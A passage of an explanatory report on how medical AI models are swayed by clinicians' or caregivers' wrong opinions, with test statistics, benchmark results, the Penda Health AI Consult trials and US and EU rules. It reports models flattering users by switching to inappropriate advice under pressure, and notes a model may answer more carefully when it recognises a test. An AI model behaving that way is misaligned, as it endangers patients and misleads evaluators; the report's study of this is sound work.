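Mishra and colleagues made a similar subtraction, which changed how the models compared. When the simulated caregiver pressed for worse care, Kimi K2.5 switched to inappropriate advice in 37.5% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 33.9%. In neutral conversations of the same length, Kimi switched in 27.5% of cases and Sol in 3.9%. The caregiver's preference therefore added about 10 percentage points for Kimi and 30 for Sol.

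McNemar's test shows whether the net change could be due to chance. It ignores the cases that came out the same both times and compares the losses with the gains, which should be about equal if the opinion has no effect. The statistic is

(30 − 10)² ÷ (30 + 10) = 400 ÷ 40 = 10.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 10 or more about twice in 1,000 tests. For the second neutral run, the statistic is 0.

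Like the average, the test misses losses and gains that cancel out. If the opinion had caused 30 losses and 30 gains, the statistic would be 0 even though 60 answers had changed. The hospital should also compare the 30 losses with the eight losses in the second neutral run. If no case appears in both groups, the same formula gives (30 − 8)² ÷ (30 + 8), or about 12.7. Any overlap makes the result larger, so the extra losses are very unlikely to be due to chance.

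Average accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many answers change. In one *MedMisBench* test, Zhou and colleagues gave 11 model configurations a true statement supporting the correct answer and false statements supporting all the others. Average accuracy fell only from 71.1% to 70.5%, but the models missed 18.7% of the questions they had originally answered correctly.

### Where the lost answers went

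Adoption shows whether the model moved to the suggested diagnosis or just became less reliable. In another *MedMisBench* test, adding a single false statement made the models lose 51.5% of their correct answers. Most of these losses (45.4% of the correct answers) were switches to the answer the statement supported. If most of a hospital's 30 lost answers became "muscle strain", the model clearly followed the suggestion. If they scattered over many diagnoses, the extra sentence may have disrupted the model in some other way.

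Weighting errors by harm can distinguish between products with the same accuracy. Suppose an error that could cause mild harm counts as 1 and one that could cause death counts as 10. If 24 of the 30 lost diagnoses could cause mild harm and six could cause death, the losses total 84. If each of the ten gains avoids an error that could cause mild harm, the net harm is 74. A product with the same gains but 30 losses that could all cause only mild harm would have a net harm of 20. The weights are a judgement, so clinicians should fix them before the test, and the hospital should also report the raw counts.

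The scoring should include what the model leaves out, such as when it correctly lists a spinal abscess but never suggests a scan. Wu and colleagues tested models on real requests from doctors to specialists and found that omissions accounted for more than 80% of the errors that could cause severe harm.

Using another model to grade the answers is quick, but the evidence on its reliability is mixed. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) found that a panel of three models agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other, though with wide margins of error. Automatic graders do worse at spotting what is missing. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026), automatic graders separated complete answers from incomplete ones with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. *IatroBench* (2026) reports that its main automatic grader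 found no harm from omissions in 86.6% of the cases where a more structured evaluation found some.

A grader can also exaggerate the effect of framing. In a sample of the caregiver conversations, switching rose by 46.7 percentage points when the caregiver pressed for worse care, according to the automatic grader, but by 20.0 and 16.7 points according to two medical trainees. Clinicians should therefore check a sample of answers from every version without knowing which version each answer came from. A single diagnosis is easier to grade than a whole plan, so the counts of switches should be more reliable than the harm scores.

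### No failures in 300 cases

Suppose a better model gets 300 cases right in the neutral version and keeps all 300 diagnoses when the wrong opinion is added. A model that fails in 1% of such cases would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of showing no failures in 300. The result therefore rules out a failure rate much above 1% at 95% confidence, but not a lower one. At a rate of 1%, a hospital whose doctors attached a wrong opinion to 10,000 such cases would see about 100 failures.

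The limit applies only to cases and opinions like those in the test. If ten of the 300 patients had a spinal abscess, the failure rate for abscesses could be as high as 26%. Running each case five times still gives a sample of 300 patients, not 1,500. The test can detect a lost diagnosis only in cases the model gets right without the opinion, so a model that is right 80% of the time needs 375 cases to produce 300 useful ones.

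### Grouping the answers by case

Researchers have begun to report results for each case across all its versions. *SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support* (Choudhury and Saha, 2026) tested three small Qwen2.5 models on 300 exam cases, each told in three patients' voices. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest models when given a plain instruction.

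| Answers to the three versions | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 19.7% | 40.3% |
| Same wrong answer every time | 27.3% | 17.0% |
| Right in some versions only | 36.7% | 32.0% |
| Wrong every time, with different answers | 16.3% | 10.7% |

Choudhury and Saha call the first row correct consistency. Adding the second row gives counterfactual consistency, the share of cases in which the model always gave the same answer. The third row is narrative sensitivity error, which covers cases the model got right in one voice but wrong in another. The larger model had an ordinary accuracy of 56.3% but was right in all three versions of only 40.3% of cases. Telling the models to ignore writing style hardly changed the larger model's narrative sensitivity error and raised the smaller one's to 43.0%.

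No physician checked that the three versions were medically equivalent, so some changes in the models' answers may have been justified. The researchers also counted the three versions of a case as separate pairs when they compared models with McNemar's test. Answers about the same case tend to be right or wrong together, so counting them separately makes the results look more certain than they are. Most of the results are strong enough to hold despite this, but one comparison with a p-value of 0.045 may not be.

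Alkaeed and colleagues use a stricter measure, which counts a case as unstable if any rewording changes the answer from right to wrong or the reverse. This measure finds rare failures, but the share of unstable cases rises with the number of rewordings. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of changing the result, nine rewordings would make 37% of cases unstable. Hospitals can compare products on this measure only if they test each product with the same number of rewordings and runs.

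Consistency is also a poor measure of accuracy. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 was the most consistent model on every set of questions and also the least accurate, at 33.0% to 43.5%. A useful figure for the hospital's test would be the share of cases that the model gets right in both the neutral version and all three versions with the wrong diagnosis.

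### What the main benchmarks vary

Most medical benchmarks give a model each case in only one form. Zhou and colleagues list six well-known benchmarks, including MedQA and OpenAI's HealthBench, as having no misleading context. They had an interest in the comparison because they were introducing a rival benchmark, but other descriptions agree with theirs. *MedHELM* gave models a standard instruction for each of its 35 benchmarks and set randomness to zero, so its scores don't measure the effects of framing or the variation between runs.

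HealthBench is larger and closer to ordinary use. It has 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for grading the answers, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). OpenAI later added HealthBench Professional, which uses physician-written conversations. About a third of its examples come from red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model fail, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* also describes a wider programme in which physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers and their comments become grading criteria.

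A physician's grading criteria can penalise an answer that accepts a user's mistake. But unless testers also run the same case without the mistake, they can't tell whether the mistake caused the bad answer or the model would have been wrong anyway.

Some newer benchmarks vary the case. *First, do NOHARM* adds 1,000 variants to 100 real consultations, changing details that should not affect the recommendation, and every model did worse on the variants. *IatroBench* asks the same question as a doctor and as a layperson. On questions where safety rules made models cautious, the share of important actions included in their answers was 13.1 percentage points lower when a layperson asked. *MedMisBench* varies both the false claim and its apparent source, and claims that appeared to come from an authority, such as a guideline or discharge note, did the most damage. None of these is quite the hospital's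 test, because a false guideline carries more weight than a colleague's guess, and changing who asks the question does not add an opinion about the diagnosis.

Developers could turn some existing benchmarks into paired tests with little work. *InclusionMed* includes 312 cases adapted from the same *New England Journal of Medicine* series that Lopez and colleagues used, with the diagnosis and expert discussion removed. These cases are already close to neutral versions, so developers would only need to add the opinions. Paired tests of conversations would take more work, since only 79 of the 388 medical benchmarks that *InclusionMed* catalogued involve several rounds.

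### Invented opinions and stubborn models

The wrong opinions used in the test can come from the hospital's own referral letters and triage notes, where doctors and nurses recorded what they actually thought. Invented opinions may be more or less persuasive than real ones. In the tests by Lopez and colleagues, real notes misled GPT-4o more than scripted ones did.

Even with real opinions, the test measures only how often the model fails when the doctor is wrong. A hospital has to estimate separately how often its doctors are wrong. In the worked example, the wrong opinion made the model lose the correct diagnosis in 22 of 200 cases, or 11%, beyond the losses expected from noise. If 15% of the opinions that doctors type are wrong, the model would lose the correct diagnosis for this reason in about 16 or 17 of every 1,000 patients.

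A model may also recognise a tidy case as a test and answer more carefully than it would on a ward. Realistic notes, with the usual abbreviations and typing errors, make this less likely but can't rule it out, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one. The hospital should keep its cases private. Wu and colleagues deliberately let two models learn their published cases, and both then scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on a set they had held back.

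The most serious objection is that a model that never changes its answer would pass a test with only wrong opinions. To guard against this, the test also includes a version with a correct opinion and a sixth version with a decisive new finding, such as a scan showing an abscess. The table compares three imaginary products that each get 160 of 200 cases right in the neutral version, and it ignores random variation between reruns.

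| Product | Correct answers lost to a wrong opinion (of 160) | Wrong answers fixed by a correct opinion (of 40) | Wrong answers fixed by a decisive finding (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows every opinion | 160 | 40 | 38 |
| Checks the opinion against the findings | 12 | 22 | 38 |

The product that doesn't change its answer looks best in the first column, but its answer wouldn't change after the scan either. Testing with the decisive finding can't identify the product that follows every opinion, because that product also changes its answer when given good evidence. A hospital needs all three columns to tell the products apart.

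Of the first two columns, the one where the doctor's diagnosis is wrong should carry more weight. A model that agrees with a correct diagnosis adds little, although one that wrongly disagrees could lead the doctor to abandon it. When the doctor is wrong, the model's answer may be the only thing pointing to the abscess.

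## Watching for the failure in clinics, and what the rules require

Testing a model before use covers only the cases and opinions a hospital has collected. Once the model is in daily use, staff may start writing their notes differently, and the developer may replace the model. Some of the most detailed evidence from daily use comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its AI Consult software sends a clinician's entries in the patient record to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which comments on possible errors. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship and then see patients on their own.

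### Three studies of AI Consult

In the first version of the system, clinicians pressed a button to get advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 of these consultations from 2024. The physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), and clinicians had fully or partly adopted 67 of them (58%). By the paper's count, clinicians acted on only 22% of the helpful advice.

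Harmful advice may have been easier to follow, which would make that contrast less alarming. The researchers audited the cases with major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician can "adopt" such advice by changing nothing, whereas following helpful advice usually means changing the plan. The audit shows that a model in real use let clinicians' mistakes through, but it can't show that the clinician's entry caused the endorsement, because nobody ran the same records without that entry.

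The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically whenever the clinician finishes a key part of the record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the medicines. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell offers advice, and a red pop-up stops the clinician until they acknowledge it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had this version with 49 who did not, randomly assigned within each of 15 clinics. The analysis covered 39,579 visits (the paper's summary prints 39,849). Penda and OpenAI carried out the study, and OpenAI paid for it.

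Physicians who did not know about AI Consult rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. In the main seven weeks, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors with AI Consult (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%. UCSF CODEX's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* cautions that the unusually high starting error rate and a non-standard measure of errors may have inflated the benefit. Pairs of physicians agreed only modestly on which visits contained a diagnostic error (kappa 0.23).

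Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether patients did better with AI Consult. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failure meant that within 14 days the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it.

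The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 1.08, but the adjusted ratio is 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08), in favour of AI Consult. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinicians and clinics, which mattered because one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. The researchers estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients (range 13 fewer to one more). Any benefit to patients within two weeks is therefore small and unproven, although experts again rated the recorded diagnoses as better.

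### What the note leaves out

The physicians who rated diagnoses read the same records as the model. Suppose a clinician saw the man with back pain and wrote "mechanical back pain after lifting" without asking about recent infections. The model and the physicians could both accept that diagnosis, and the visit would count as a success.

AI Consult can catch some omissions. Penda set it to raise a red alert when vital signs are missing, so the clinician would have to address a missing temperature. But Penda relaxed the rules on missing history, because following every such alert would have changed the clinicians' note-taking too much. The unasked question about a skin infection would therefore be easier to miss.

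Software can also use a recorded fact to prompt a clinician to look for one that nobody has checked. Michigan Public (2026) describes Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who thought an infant had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The software could not have raised that alert if nobody had recorded the heart rate.

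Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study by Korom and colleagues. In three, the software could not have helped, because the clinician never entered the important detail or the patient left early. Physicians still found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the software's last response on the diagnosis was green, compared with 46.2% where it was red.

### A silent run and a hidden second answer

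A hospital can begin with a silent run, in which the model processes real patients' records but staff don't see its answers. This shows how the model handles the hospital's own notes before it can influence anyone. Penda built a silent mode and left it on for the clinicians without AI Consult, which let the researchers count the alerts those clinicians would have received.

Hiding alerts can put patients at risk. One patient in that group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse, died after the software had silently raised several red alerts about the heart and lungs. The researchers judged the death potentially preventable. A silent run should therefore have an end date, and a clinician should read the most serious hidden alerts as they arrive, even though acting on them will slightly distort the results.

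During the run, the software can send each record to the model twice, once as written and once in neutral wording. AI Consult already contacts the model before the clinician fills in the diagnosis, so a similar system could store a list of possible diagnoses at that point. Notes written before then may still contain an opinion, which the software would need to remove.

Removing every hint of the doctors' suspicions from a case summary is difficult. *The 5R's of large language model-assisted diagnosis* (Barish, Auerbach and Ranji, 2026) describes a woman with cancer who is short of breath, and whose doctors first blame pneumonia and worsening heart failure. The sample summary for the model leaves out those diagnoses but mentions three days of antibiotics and diuretics, so a model could infer what her doctors suspected. Deleting the treatments would also delete the fact that she got worse on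 them, which is evidence against both diagnoses. A neutral summary should keep the treatments and her response to them, but leave out the stated reason for giving them.

The software then compares the two answers with the clinician's first entry. These are some possible results for the man with back pain.

| Clinician's first entry | Model with full note | Model with neutral version | What it may mean |
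|---|---|---|---|
| Strain | Strain | Abscess | The model followed the clinician, so someone should check |
| Strain | Abscess | Abscess | The model disagrees openly, and the clinician can see it |
| Strain | Strain | Strain | All are right, or the record lacks the finding that matters |
| Abscess | Abscess | Strain | The clinician's opinion may have corrected the model |

Once the system is live, the first row should trigger an alert. But the two answers will sometimes differ by chance. Penda has about 1,000 visits a day, so if chance alone added a dangerous diagnosis to 5% of neutral answers, the clinics would get about 50 false alerts a day. If these chance additions were independent, running the neutral version twice and requiring the same diagnosis both times would cut the false alerts to two or three a day. The real number would be higher, because the same patients are likely to get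 chance additions in both runs.

Timing matters as well. Penda found that clinicians struggled to act on advice that arrived after they had explained the plan to the patient.

For each visit, the software should log the clinician's first diagnosis, both model answers, the model version, any alert and the final diagnosis, with timestamps. The first diagnosis logged won't always be the clinician's first thought. At Penda, some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines.

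### When doctor and model agree more often

Penda's managers tracked a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the software's last response in any category was red. It started at 35% to 40% in both groups, then fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed near 40% among the others. The share of visits that began with a red response also fell with AI Consult, from 45% to 35%, which Korom and colleagues interpret as clinicians learning to avoid mistakes.

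The physicians' ratings support that explanation, but they don't rule out others. Penda coached clinicians to act on alerts and showed them how their rates ranked against their colleagues'. Some clinicians may have learned which wording turns the light green. In another system, agreement could rise because clinicians have stopped questioning the model, or because the model follows whatever diagnosis they enter.

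The log can help separate these explanations. If clinicians are learning, later tests should confirm more of their first diagnoses. If they are deferring to the model, their first diagnoses will stay much the same, but they will change more of them after seeing its answer. If the model is following clinicians, its answers will match theirs more often when it is given the full note than when it is given the neutral version.

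Reviewing alerts alone would miss that last problem, because a model that accepts a wrong diagnosis raises no alert. In the randomised trial, experts reviewed 1,000 responses with red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate. This is useful evidence about the alerts, but reviewers also need a random sample of visits where the light stayed green. Clinicians can also treat a model's agreement as a reason to check. When a model agrees entirely, Barish and colleagues advise asking it to argue against the leading diagnosis.

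### Missed diagnoses that never come back

A hospital can find out who was right by reviewing patients whose diagnosis changed after a return visit, a scan or an admission. As in any review of diagnostic error, reviewers should judge the first visit before they learn the outcome. They should also follow up some patients chosen at random, because hospitals never learn of many diagnoses they miss. The patient may go elsewhere, recover without an explanation or die at home.

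Penda phones patients eight days after a visit, but only about 39% of those in the 2025 study responded. Return visits can also be misleading. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care outside Penda than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

Serious outcomes are too rare to serve as an early warning. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest change in rare events such as hospital admissions and deaths could take more than 100,000 patients. A hospital that sees 50 patients a day would need over five years to reach that number, and the model's developer would probably replace the model several times in that period.

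### What the rules ask

Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which decision-support software counts as a medical device. The latest version, dated 29 January 2026, is non-binding guidance. Software is not regulated as a device if it meets four criteria set by law. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information, and must support a clinician's decision without directing it. It must also let the clinician independently review the basis for its advice, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

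The FDA recommends that developers describe the software's data and validation and tell clinicians about missing inputs. It defines automation bias and notes that urgency makes it worse, so software for time-critical decisions fails the test of independent review. But independent review works best for catching the software's mistakes. A clinician who made the original mistake is reviewing advice based on their own diagnosis. A doctor who already believes the patient has a muscle strain, for example, can follow every step of the model's reasoning and find nothing wrong.

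The 2026 revision also relaxes the treatment of software that gives only one recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a tool that names a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA does not specify how developers should decide when one recommendation is appropriate. A confident referral line could lead a model to rate the alternatives as improbable. Developers could guard against this by checking that the model gives the same single diagnosis when the case is worded neutrally.

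In another FDA example, the agency would not enforce device requirements on software that sorts patients with chronic low back pain into care pathways, but would regulate software that does the same for back pain from an injury or another emergency. A patient with years of back trouble who develops an abscess could be sorted by the unregulated software because of an old "chronic" label.

None of the four criteria requires a test of framing. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to show that clinicians can review the advice independently. Such a test could include wrong opinions. The guidance does not set out the other requirements for software that counts as a device.

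A separate US rule covers predictive tools that developers supply with certified health record software. Developers must disclose details including each tool's intended use, uses to avoid, and training and test data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). These disclosures, often called model cards, do not have to include a test of how clinician framing affects the tool.

On 29 December 2025, the federal office for health information technology (ASTP/ONC) published *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, which proposed abolishing the model card requirements. The office took comments until 27 February 2026. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the removal would take effect when the office publishes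 a final rule.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals more directly with these risks. It classes AI as high-risk when it is, or is part of, a medical device that needs outside assessment. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. Article 15 addresses feedback loops, in which a system's biased output influences its later input, but only in systems that keep learning after launch. A fixed model that reads a diagnosis in its own earlier summary creates a similar loop, but the article does not clearly cover it. The Act also requires testing against measures chosen in advance, but does not name framing as one of them.

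The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest, so the deadline depends on whether that change has become law.

### Whether to require a test of framing

Hospitals and developers have little reason to look for this failure on their own. Agweyu and colleagues argue that monitoring after launch should be standard practice, but that it is unclear why anyone would accept the extra work unless the law required it. A required test would also let hospitals compare products, which they can't do if each developer chooses its own cases. The test would also address a gap in the FDA's approach, since independent review is weakest when the reviewer supplied the wrong diagnosis.

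These checks would mainly take up people's time. In the randomised trial, running the model cost about $0.04 per patient, or $16,000 a year for Penda's 400,000 visits, and a hidden second answer might cost a similar amount. A small hospital may have more trouble finding 200 cases with confirmed diagnoses and clinicians free to check them than paying for the model. Developers also spend time on paperwork. ASTP/ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2026) estimates that its proposed changes to certification would save them more than 1.4 million hours in the first year, although it does not attribute all of that to model cards.

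Delay could also harm patients. Korom and colleagues estimate that AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year at Penda, so a three-month delay would mean about 5,500 more visits with such errors. The randomised trial's estimate implies 500 fewer treatment failures with AI Consult over 100,000 visits, which is about three months' worth. But the range runs from 1,300 fewer to 100 more, so delay might not harm patients.

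The objection to model cards applies here too, because no study seems to have shown that hospitals miss fewer diagnoses when they test for framing. A fixed public test could also reward developers for training a model to pass it. These are good reasons to start with a limited requirement. Developers could run the paired test on a shared, private set of cases for each new version and publish the results, including how often the model accepts a correct opinion. A small hospital would then need to check only a sample of its own cases, which it could do during the silent run without delaying the launch.
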